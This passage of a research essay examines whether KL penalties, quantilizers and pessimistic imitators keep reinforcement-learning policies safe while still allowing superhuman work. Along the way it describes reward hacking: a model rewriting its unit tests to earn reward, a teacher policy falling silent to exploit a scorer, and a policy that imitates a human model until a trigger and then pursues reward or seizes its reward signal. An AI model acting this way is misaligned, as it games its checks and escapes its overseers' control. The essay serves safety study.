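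| Any policy within a KL limit | 4.6 | 25% |
| Any policy within a KL limit | 10 | 52% |

The quantilizer gives up little ordinary performance in return. If answers score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1 percent average about 140. The best policy with the same KL divergence would average about 145. The quantilizer loses much more on rare successes. If the reference produces a solution once in a million attempts, the quantilizer produces it at most once in 10,000, whereas a policy with a KL limit of 13.8 nats could produce it every time.

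If the reference policy is human behavior, a quantilizer can do far better than the average demonstrator, but it can't routinely produce insights that humans reach only once in a million tries.

The cap on probabilities also caps expected harm. If the reference policy does an average of $k$ units of harm that the reward doesn't measure, a 1 percent quantilizer does at most $100k$ on average. Taylor proves that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected reward. But the cap doesn't protect against common harms. If people do something harmful in 2 percent of cases and the reward favors it, the quantilizer might do it every time.

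Repeated decisions weaken the cap too. If a quantilizer samples each of five steps separately from the top 1 percent, a whole sequence can become up to $100^5$, or 10 billion, times as likely, so the cap no longer limits the chance of a one-in-a-billion disaster. Sampling whole plans avoids this, but people's whole plans are harder to model, and a quantilizer's safety depends on how accurately it models what people do.

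*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the guarantee also requires an upper limit on how much good the reward can fail to measure. Without that limit, large unmeasured benefits in ordinary demonstrations can offset large unmeasured harms in the top-scoring ones, so the demonstrations look acceptable on average even though the top 1 percent are terrible. If unmeasured benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

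Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one game, the player was supposed to make a hopping robot travel forward, but the reward measured how far the robot leaned. Agents that maximized the flawed rewards scored well on them but did badly on the real tasks, where the quantilizers beat them in all three games. Only one quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players. It copied the top 1 percent of 3,835 hopping demonstrations, or about 38 of them. In the other two games, a car on a hill and video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

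### Rewards with extreme errors

With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can achieve any average reward with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the policy may gain nothing in true quality. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit.

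How much selecting by reward improves quality depends on the tails of the error distribution. For example, suppose the true quality of the reference's outputs is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward is quality plus an independent error. If the error has the same distribution, the top 0.1 percent of outputs by reward have an average quality of about 2.4, and the top millionth about 3.5. If the error instead exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, those averages are only about 0.3 and 0.03. Stricter selection then makes the result worse, because the highest rewards come almost entirely from error.

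A quantilizer selects the top outputs by reward, so it doesn't recover the lost quality either. But it still caps the probability of each output, which limits how often a disaster can occur.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a chat model roughly followed a normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. But the guarantee for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

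A reward with a fixed maximum rules out this failure, but not the rare disaster in the table. If a checker mistakenly scores the disaster 1 and ordinary answers 0, a policy with a budget of 10 nats can still earn the most reward by producing the disaster about half the time.

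## Does the penalty still protect when the human policy is only a learned model?

Ideally, a KL penalty would use a trusted person's policy as its reference, but designers have only a model trained to predict what people do. Cohen and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the silent teacher, show that a policy can stay close to such a model while doing things that the people the model imitates would never do.

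### Close to the model, far from the person

Their first example has only two outcomes. Suppose a doctor never prescribes a certain drug, but a model of the doctor gives it a probability of 1 percent. The divergence from the doctor to the model is $\ln(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01 nats, so the model looks excellent. A trained policy that prescribes the drug 1 percent of the time has no divergence from the model, but its divergence from the doctor is infinite because the doctor never prescribes the drug. If the policy were allowed to diverge from the model by 4.6 nats, it could prescribe the drug to every patient.

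The trouble comes from the direction of the divergence. Training a model to predict people reduces the divergence from people to the model, which is large when the model rules out something people do but grows very little when the model allows something they don't. The penalty then keeps the trained policy close to the model, but neither step keeps the divergence from the trained policy to people small.

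Some other measures of distance would be worse than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If this distance is limited to 0.1, the best policy can move 10 percent of its probability to the highest-reward behavior, even if the reference is the real doctor, who would never behave that way. A KL penalty measured from the real doctor would forbid this.

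### What it costs to switch

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe how a person acts. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, then uses Bayes's rule to shift weight toward the programs that predict the person's actions best. This method, called Solomonoff induction, favors simple explanations but never discards a complicated one that fits the data.

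For any program in the list, there is a slightly longer one that amounts to "act like this until event $E$ happens, then pursue the highest reward." If $E$ has never happened, the original program and the switching program have made identical predictions, so no amount of data can favor either. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the switching program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The same is true for every program in the list. When $E$ happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on pursuing the reward, and a policy $\pi^*$ that does so has a divergence from the imitator $\xi$ of

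$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \Delta\ \text{bits}\ \approx\ 0.69\,\Delta\ \text{nats}$$

The extra instructions have to recognize the event, compute the reward, set a target reward and search for a plan that meets it. The policy's designer can set the target as close to the maximum as they like, though some targets take longer to describe. The bound does not depend on how the person behaves or how long the policy acts afterward.

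Suppose the switch has a weight of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and ordinary models of the person give each of the policy's actions a probability of one in four. Each action then makes the switch four times as plausible relative to ordinary behavior. After ten actions the two explanations are equally likely, and the policy has used 19 bits, or 13.2 nats. All its later actions together use less than one more bit, because the imitator gives them probabilities that quickly approach one. If the penalty were measured against a person who really chose each action a quarter of the time, 100 actions would use 200 bits.

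More training data helps very little. It is evidence against a switch in the person's behavior only if the triggering event has already happened and the person carried on as usual, and some simple events will always be yet to happen. For example, "the trillionth action" is a short description of an event that takes a very long time to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy can therefore imitate the model until such an event and save its KL budget for afterward.

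### How much carries over to real models?

Nobody can build this imitator, because Solomonoff induction is not computable. The danger also depends on an optimizer that can find a high-reward plan, and on a reward that is harmful to nearly maximize. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of the reward signal from people. With a correct reward, the same loophole would let a policy reach superhuman performance at a modest KL divergence.

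We can't tell from the theorem how large $\Delta$ is in practice. If the switch took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, far above the experiment's budgets of 10 and 20 nats. But a policy allowed 0.01 nats per token would reach 693 nats in about 70,000 tokens.

It is also uncertain whether neural networks resemble the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever that networks generalize well because they also favor short programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor favors hypotheses that are short in some description language, so a bias toward simplicity is not enough to show that networks resemble the ideal imitator. A behavior that a short computer program can produce may not be simple for a network.

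A small average error also doesn't show that a network behaves like the ideal imitator in new situations. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor whose expected loss is within $\eta$ bits of the ideal. In an environment with prior weight $w$, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most of order $\log(1/w)$, but the approximate predictor's error can be larger by order $\eta/w$. If $w$ is one in a million and $\eta$ is 0.01, the ideal predictor's bound is about 20 and the extra error can be about 10,000, ignoring constants. Averaged over all environments, the extra error is only of order 0.01.

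A network could therefore predict people almost ideally on average and still be badly wrong in the rare situations the theorem is about. It might assign a much higher or much lower probability to a switch to strange behavior than the ideal imitator would. If the probability were lower, the KL penalty would restrain the policy more than the theorem suggests.

### The silent teacher

In the silent-teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the reference policy. A classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 and gave empty replies 0.5. Because a conversation ended after 256 tokens, shorter turns allowed more exchanges and could earn a higher total. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and scored 0.9, six would fit and earn 5.4. If a silent exchange took eight tokens, 32 would fit and earn 16.

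Besides falling silent, the teacher with a budget of 20 nats switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, it moved toward silence less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts, and the table shows which one it preferred and how often.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and 10-nat policy | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
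| Reference and 20-nat policy | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats. If they are right, the policy was further from real people than from the model of them. This is a reasonable guess about the training data, but they did not check it. The evidence also comes from only three training runs with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which they discarded because the agent earned much less reward.

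The experiment left one step of the argument untested. In the theorem, a high-reward plan incurs little penalty because "pursue the highest reward" is a short instruction, and the ideal imitator has unlimited computing power to work out what it implies. Silence incurs little penalty because it is itself a simple pattern. Mixtral can continue a run of empty turns, but it probably can't work out the best plan for an arbitrary reward and then predict that a person would follow it. The experiment therefore shows that crude behavior can incur little penalty under a learned model, but it doesn't show that a sophisticated plan can.

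### Later tests

More recent experiments test how well a learned reference prevents reward hacking, but they do not fill this gap. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles and a file of tests for its answers. They told it to leave the file unchanged, but it could earn the reward by rewriting the tests instead of solving the puzzle. The reference policy had learned from another AI model's demonstrations. With KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the hacking rate stayed above 96 percent.

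Damani and colleagues attribute this to the penalty working on tokens while cheating is a property of the whole answer. But if the training objective sums the token penalties, the total is the divergence for the whole answer. A better explanation may be that the penalty for cheating was too small. A tenth of the demonstrations cheated, so a policy that always cheats has a divergence of only about 2.3 nats even from a perfect model of the demonstrator. At the highest coefficient, the penalty would be 0.023, compared with a reward of 1. This makes the result a warning about weak penalties and flawed demonstrations more than about errors in a learned model.

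A small penalty can also work. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 kept strict reward hacking at or below 0.7 percent on all but one type of prompt, compared with 42 to 55 percent without it. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. Whether a given weight is enough depends on how rarely the reference policy produces the exploit.

### An imitator that asks for help

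To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy. A pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, instead of averaging over possible models. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person for help. The method comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) and extends the idea behind the pessimistic agent with a mentor.

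To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are three models of a doctor and $\alpha=0.1$:

| | Weight | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Second model | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
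| Third model | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Ordinary average | | 0.78 | 0.145 | 0.075 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

The third model falls below the cutoff. If the first model is correct, the doctor never prescribes C, yet the ordinary average gives C a probability of 7.5 percent. An optimizer that always prescribed C would have a divergence of 2.6 nats from that average and an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

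The guarantee follows directly. As long as the true model of the person, $\mu$, is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. For every policy $\pi$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the actual person. Switching programs no longer help the optimizer, because adding another plausible model can only lower the imitator's probabilities. When a new situation makes the plausible models disagree, the imitator asks for help.

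A smaller $\alpha$ makes the true model more likely to stay on the list, but it also admits more models, so the imitator asks more questions. With $\alpha=0.04$, the third model in the example would count as plausible. The imitator would then assign every drug a probability of zero and always ask. To keep the true model on the list with 99 percent probability, $\alpha$ must be below a hundredth of that model's initial weight, and designers would have to estimate that weight.

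Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that questions eventually become rare, but their bound is very loose. For two actions, an initial weight of one in a million and $\alpha=10^{-8}$, it limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about $5\times10^{31}$. Results were more encouraging in a small simulation, where the imitator learned to choose restaurants for a travel agent's three clients, starting from about half a million possible models of the agent. It asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which involved a client's request. Clients would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes, but none did in any of 20 runs.

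That simulation worked because its list of models was short and included the true one. To imitate real people, the imitator would have to compare a vast number of programs, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to approximate that comparison faithfully. They suggest that several separately trained models might represent the plausible programs. But where a catastrophe is possible, they hesitate to endorse this without a strong argument that the models cover everything relevant.

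*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a practical method based on a similar idea. The method picks one of $k$ models at random and samples an output from it. It then averages the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give this output, divides by the average over all $k$, and accepts the output with that probability. With three models and $s=2$, if two models give an output a probability of 0.001 and the third gives it 0.1, the method accepts it about 3 percent of the time. After $R$ rejections, it returns no answer.

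The chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models, and nobody has to know which models those are. But even harmless language models may agree so little that the method often declines to answer. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of acceptance, the method declines 37 percent of the time with 100 tries. It can also reject an excellent answer that only one model would give, which Kalai and colleagues consider unavoidable because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

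### What the repair gives up

Cohen and colleagues concede that any KL penalty against radically inhuman behavior "could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence," but they still expect "decently-superhuman performance." The earlier calculations support both statements, because a KL limit allows a policy to match a person's rare best attempts every time but prevents it from doing anything the person would never do.

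The pessimistic imitator makes rare solutions harder to reach than the person's own policy would. Suppose a researcher has a good idea once in 1,000 attempts, but one plausible model of the researcher puts the chance at one in 10 million. A policy that always produces the idea diverges by 6.9 nats from the researcher and by at least 16.1 nats from the imitator. If some plausible model gives the idea zero probability, the policy can't produce it without the researcher's help, and the researcher may not think of it when asked.

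A commenter discussing the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps they would never have taken. Another commenter replied that if past rewards are a good enough guide to a new situation, past behavior may be too. That reply helps if a cure combines steps researchers might plausibly take, but not if it needs a step nobody would take, because an accurate prediction of normal behavior would leave that step out.

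Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, accept a similar limit in a successor to the pessimistic agent with a mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's world-models allow for rewards as low as $-L$. When something unprecedented happens, the agent can't rule out a lasting loss, and if its expected value falls to −1, a mentor takes over. With $L=1{,}000$, a 0.2 percent chance that every later reward will be −1,000 is enough. Open-mindedness about unprecedented events weakens a KL penalty, but it makes this agent safer by leading it to hand control to the mentor.

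This agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. If $L$ is large enough, it also never causes a given simple kind of event before a mentor does. Like its predecessor, the agent isn't computable and doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so the rule also blocks simple kinds of success that no mentor can achieve.

### Cheap exploits and costly solutions

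A KL penalty toward a learned reference can fail to keep a policy human-like and still hold back its best work. Suppose the reference produces a crude exploit once in 1,000 attempts and a brilliant proof once in a trillion, and a flawed checker gives both a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, the best policy under the penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the exploit stays a billion times as common as the proof, whatever the penalty's strength.

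If the checker correctly gave the exploit no reward, the policy could find the proof more than half the time only if $\beta$ were below about 0.036, half the threshold for the one-in-a-million solution. At that $\beta$, the penalty for always using a one-in-1,000 exploit is 0.25, so it would do little to stop any exploit that the checker still rewarded.

Damani and colleagues found a similar conflict in story writing, where the reference model had learned from human stories and the reward came from a judge model that compared each new story with a human one. A stronger KL penalty made the stories more like human ones but limited the gain in reward. Even with the strongest penalty they tried, the stories were less human-like than those from a method that directly rewarded resemblance to human writing.

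In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) argues that a constant KL penalty reduces reward hacking but also keeps a policy from finding solutions absent from the reference model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma designers face when their reference policy and reward are both poor. A strong penalty keeps the policy's performance near the reference's low level, while a weaker one lets the policy exploit the reward's errors.

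## Can the limit be raised without giving up the protection?

Developers can give a policy more room by moving the reference policy during training, measuring the distance from it differently, or collecting new data so that fewer useful actions count as unfamiliar. Weakening the penalty also gives the policy more room, so each of these methods is worth using only if it allows more good new behavior than a weaker penalty would for the same loss of protection.

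### Moving the reference policy

A reference reset replaces the reference policy with the current one. This resets the KL penalty to zero, so the policy can start moving away again from its new starting point. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes penalizing distance from a changing reference as standard practice.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used resets to keep a 1.5-billion-parameter model improving through about 16,000 GPU-hours of training. When they extended the first stage without a reset, the model's scores on competitive programming problems fell sharply. At other times progress stalled and the KL divergence jumped. In each case they reset the reference, cleared the optimizer's record of past updates, and resumed training. By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7 percentage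 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

These gains can't be attributed to the resets alone, because Liu and colleagues also added training data, changed the reward and doubled the number of attempts per question between stages. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the required format. Their penalty was tiny, at $\beta=0.0001$, so clearing the optimizer may have mattered as much as moving the reference. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL, which also uses resets, still lost more questions than it gained.

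Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a small reward model for the training signal and treating a larger one's scores as the ground truth. With a fixed reference model, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2 percent of the time. Resetting the reference model every 200 steps raised this to 78.1 percent. Two of the other three models also improved, by 8 and 16 points, while the best one stayed at about 82 percent.

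In theory, resets shouldn't beat a weaker penalty at all. If training finds the best policy in every round, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the best policy for a single round with the penalty $\beta/k$. But none of the fixed penalties that Ackermann and colleagues tried on the 1-billion-parameter model matched the resets. Lowering the penalty gradually helped, though not as much. The two approaches reached similar scores on the small reward model, and the resets scored much higher with the true judge.

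Their explanation is that after each reset, the reward rises quickly and levels off, and with further training the policy settles where small changes to it barely affect the reward. A high score that disappears when the policy changes slightly is more likely to come from a mistake in the reward model, such as a bonus for odd formatting. Consistent with this, the small reward model agreed better with the judge once the policy had settled.

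The result may not extend far beyond summarization. On a broader set of instructions, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep rewards directly and drops the KL penalty, did best at all three sizes. But it doesn't limit how far a policy moves, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favor a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

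### How small steps add up

After a reset, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original human model. Suppose that model produces a disastrous output once in a billion attempts, and a flawed checker gives the disaster a reward of 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta=0.2$, a policy that reaches the best point in every round goes through these stages:

| Round | Chance of disaster | KL divergence from latest reference (nats) | KL divergence from original model (nats) |
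|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6.7 million | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| 2 | 1 in 45,000 | less than 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.33% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 33% | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.0 | 20.4 |

Each of the five rounds moves the policy by at most 1.3 nats, and these moves add up to about 2.3 nats, but the policy ends 20.4 nats from where it started. KL divergences don't add up the way distances do, so limiting each round doesn't limit how far the policy ends up from the start.

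Resets are attractive because a brilliant solution would become common in the same way. Developers can still inspect the policy between rounds. Someone who read 100 outputs after the third round would miss the disaster 72 percent of the time, but would almost certainly see it after the fourth. Inspection only helps if the reviewer recognizes a disaster on reading it and nobody has acted on the outputs yet. Developers could also add a fixed limit measured from the original model, but this would restore the ceiling along with the bound.

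### Measuring the distance differently

The usual penalty, reverse KL, grows when the policy adds behavior that is rare under the reference. The search that Jacob and colleagues studied uses forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which instead grows when the policy drops behavior found in the reference.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the reference never gives it. If the policy gives this answer with probability $q$ and otherwise acts like the reference, then under a forward KL penalty with coefficient $\alpha$ it maximizes

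$$q+\alpha\ln(1-q)$$

The best choice is $q=1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the policy gives the new answer 90 percent of the time, and every old behavior keeps a tenth of its former probability, so forward KL protects old skills. Reverse KL with the same coefficient would rule out the new answer. But forward KL offers almost no protection against a bad reward. If the checker were wrong and the new answer were disastrous, the policy would still give it 90 percent of the time.

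Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* that reverse KL limits language models to their starting abilities. They trained models with forward KL and a bonus for varied outputs. One version also flattened the reference model's probabilities where the reward was low, to encourage exploration there. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on two years of the AIME. Each figure is the percentage of questions the model would solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. "Hard" questions are those the starting model never solved in 2,048 attempts.

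| Training | 2024, all | 2024, hard | 2025, all | 2025, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.7 | 0 | 64.6 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | 74.4 | 25.0 | 65.7 | 16.6 |
| Forward KL | 68.8 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 22.0 |
| Forward KL, flattened reference | 80.9 | 35.0 | 71.4 | 47.9 |

The results are encouraging, but I doubt they show that reverse KL sets the ceiling. Each contest has about 30 questions, so one question is worth more than three points, and the two forward KL versions swap places between the years. The model trained with reverse KL also solved some questions that the starting model had failed to solve. With the penalty coefficient of 0.001, always giving a one-in-a-million answer reduces a reward of 1 by only 0.014, which can hardly have held the model back. The model was more likely limited by learning only from its own attempts, as were models trained without any KL penalty.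 Deng and colleagues also update the reference during training, which makes the effect of changing the divergence harder to isolate, and they report that their advantage shrinks when the model gets few attempts.

Chi-squared divergence goes the other way and charges much more for making rare outputs common:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1$$

We can compare this limit with others using the 1 percent quantilizer from earlier, which makes no output more than 100 times as likely as before. Its reverse KL divergence is 4.6 nats and its chi-squared divergence is 99. The table shows how likely a policy could make two rare outputs under each limit, with forward KL also set at 4.6 nats.

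| Limit | Solution, once in a million | Disaster, once in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, 4.6 nats | 99% | 99% |
| Reverse KL, 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |
| Chi-squared, 99 | 1% | 1 in 3,200 |
| No output over 100 times as likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

All four limits depend only on how rare an output is, so a solution and a disaster of the same rarity get the same limit. The limits differ in how they respond when the disaster is rarer. Making an output a thousand times rarer barely changes its limit under reverse KL, but divides it by about 32 under chi-squared. If the worst outcomes are much rarer in human behavior than the discoveries people want, a chi-squared penalty can block most of the harm and still let a one-in-a-million solution become 10,000 times as common.

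It also closes a loophole for heavy-tailed rewards. For any reward whose variance under the reference is finite,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\ \le\ \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(r)}$$

In the earlier example of a reward that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, a policy could raise its average by 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The reward's variance is 0.75, so the same gain requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. But a chi-squared penalty is worse than the usual penalty for surpassing human performance, because it gives up more of the rare successes.

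A penalty can also be based on how unfamiliar a policy's situations are instead of its actions. Suppose drivers nudge the wheel left or right with equal probability at each of 20 moments. A policy that always nudges left takes an ordinary action every time, but ends up where drivers arrive about once in a million trips. A state-visitation penalty applies to where the car ends up, but not to an unusual maneuver that brings it back to a familiar position. It therefore leaves room for new methods with familiar results, but gives no guarantee about the maneuver itself, which could cause harm that the description of the state leaves out.

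Such a penalty is hard to compute offline, since the learner has to predict which states a new policy would reach. It also makes little difference for language models, because their state is all the text so far, and an unusual word always leads to an unusual state.

### Turning untried actions into tried ones

New data can raise the limit without changing the penalty. In the hospital example, a cautious learner rejected treatment C after five cases but would have chosen it after 19 successes in 20. Doctors choose C for one patient in 200, so the hospital would have to wait for about 3,000 more patients to get the other fifteen cases by chance, while a deliberate trial would need only fifteen patients.

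In offline-to-online learning, the policy first learns from the fixed record, then acts, and the results join the training data for the next round. The uncertainty penalty still guards against estimates based on little data, but the designers can no longer be sure that the policy will act only in ways people have already tested.

But a purely pessimistic policy would never prescribe C, so it would never collect the fifteen cases. Something else has to produce the unfamiliar action, such as randomness in the policy, a human correction or a planned experiment.

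Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, applied the idea to eight robot tasks, including folding towels, pouring, and pushing a T-shaped block into position. Each offline round has four steps:

1. The learner estimates the values of actions from all the data so far, with a method that avoids rating unrecorded actions.
2. It adjusts the policy slightly and uses a learned model of the task to predict the effect. It keeps the change only if the predicted improvement is at least 5 percent.
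3. The robot tries the task with the new policy, and a person usually marks each success.
4. The attempts join the data, and a new clone trained on everything becomes the starting point for the next round.

A shorter stage of online reinforcement learning follows, to remove the remaining failures.

| Stage | Data added | Hours of collection | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 804 human demonstrations | 12.5 | 67.8% |
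| Offline rounds | 3,965 robot attempts | 45.3 | 91.8% |
| Online learning | 3,037 robot attempts | 39.5 | 100% |

Most of the improvement came in the stage called offline, but that stage used nearly 4,000 new attempts, so the 24-point gain doesn't show what pessimistic learning could have achieved from the demonstrations alone. The gain is consistent with the StarCraft results, where repeated rounds of improvement failed when the learner had no new games to correct its estimates.

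The perfect score is also less certain than it looks, because most tasks had only 50 test attempts. A robot that fails 5 percent of the time still has about an 8 percent chance of succeeding in all 50. The evidence is stronger for towel folding, which the robot completed 250 times in a row.

Physical Intelligence separates the two sources of improvement more clearly in *π\*0.6*. Its method, RECAP, trains a value function to predict how long a task will take, then labels each recorded action as better or worse than a threshold. The policy learns from all the actions and their labels, and at test time it gets the "better" label as an instruction. Bad attempts remain useful because the policy learns from them which actions go with the "worse" label.

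Before practicing the target tasks, the robot's policy went through this training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and was then fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task. This combination did better than ordinary supervised training. Success at folding T-shirts and shorts was already close to its maximum before practice, and two rounds of practice raised the number of items folded per hour by about 50 percent. On the harder tasks of making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and cut failures roughly in half. Demonstrations were therefore nearly enough for reliability on the easy task, but the improvements in speed and on the harder tasks depended on new trials.

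In box assembly, output per hour dropped after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second. Each of these rounds took 600 unassisted attempts and 360 in which an expert could step in. Two other learning methods, given the same practice data for T-shirts and shorts, struggled to improve on the pre-practice policy, so the data alone was not enough.

### Faster than the operator, slower than a hand

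Lei and colleagues compared their robot with people on the block-pushing task. In the same amount of time, the robot succeeded 20 times, the expert who had recorded the demonstrations 17 times, and a beginner 13 times. So on this task, a policy that started from one person's demonstrations became faster than that person. In tabletop bowling, the robot succeeded in all 25 attempts, while its human opponents succeeded in 14 of 25.

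The block-pushing expert operated the robot remotely, which slows people down. *SPEEDTUNING* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an operator using a popular remote-control system needs over 15 seconds to cut some tape and stick it on a box, a job that takes less than five by hand. A robot can therefore beat its best demonstrator and still fall far short of what people can do by hand.

Yuan and colleagues narrow this gap by keeping the cloned movements and learning only how fast to run them. Their speed policy chooses a multiplier for each short stretch of movement, and reinforcement learning rewards it for both speed and success. When the robot pours almonds, for example, it moves quickly through most of the task and slows down to pour, which cut the task from 500 time steps to 200. Across tasks, the robot worked more than 2.4 times as fast, though it succeeded slightly less often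 in some real-world tests. At that rate, the tape would still take more than six seconds.

Changing only the speed keeps the robot on paths that people demonstrated, which makes its behavior easier to predict. But it still gives up some safety, because a movement that is harmless at the original speed can spill or break something at four times that speed, and the robot has to learn where that happens by trying the faster movements.

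### Does exploration bring back the risk?

Exploration requires a system to act on guesses, which pessimism is meant to prevent. The untried drug combination shows the harm this can do. An additive model predicted a success rate of 0.80, but suppose the drugs interfere and the true rate is 0.20. If 20 patients receive the combination, about four will recover, compared with 12 on drug Y. Those results put the combination's true rate below 0.51 with 95 percent confidence, so the hospital can drop it. The hospital has learned something that no number of ordinary records could have revealed, but about eight fewer patients have recovered.

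Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A badly folded towel can be unfolded, and the failed attempt wastes about a minute. Even with such low stakes, Lei and colleagues ended some attempts early for safety and chose not to test one version of their policy on removing fruit from a juicer, because its movements on that task were too jerky. *π\*0.6* also relied on people to reset the scene, judge results and step in.

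Where failure would be harmful, a policy can try untested actions in a simulator instead. This works well in Go because a program can reproduce the rules exactly. A simulated robot hand or patient is only as accurate as the model behind it, and a policy trained to seek high rewards will exploit the model's errors. If a hospital's simulator assumed that drug effects add up, it could show a drug combination working even if the drugs interfered with each other in real patients, and simulating a million patients would not reveal the error.

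A reliable check on results removes a different danger, that a model will learn the wrong lesson from new attempts. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without a KL penalty. When a fixed rule checked the answers, accuracy rose from 37.5 to 72.9 percent, and adding a penalty made almost no difference. When another language model of the same size judged the answers, accuracy fell to 1.9 percent, even though the judge was given the correct answers. With the same judge and a KL penalty, accuracy reached 55.5 percent. Whether a developer can safely drop the penalty therefore depends heavily on how reliable the checker is.

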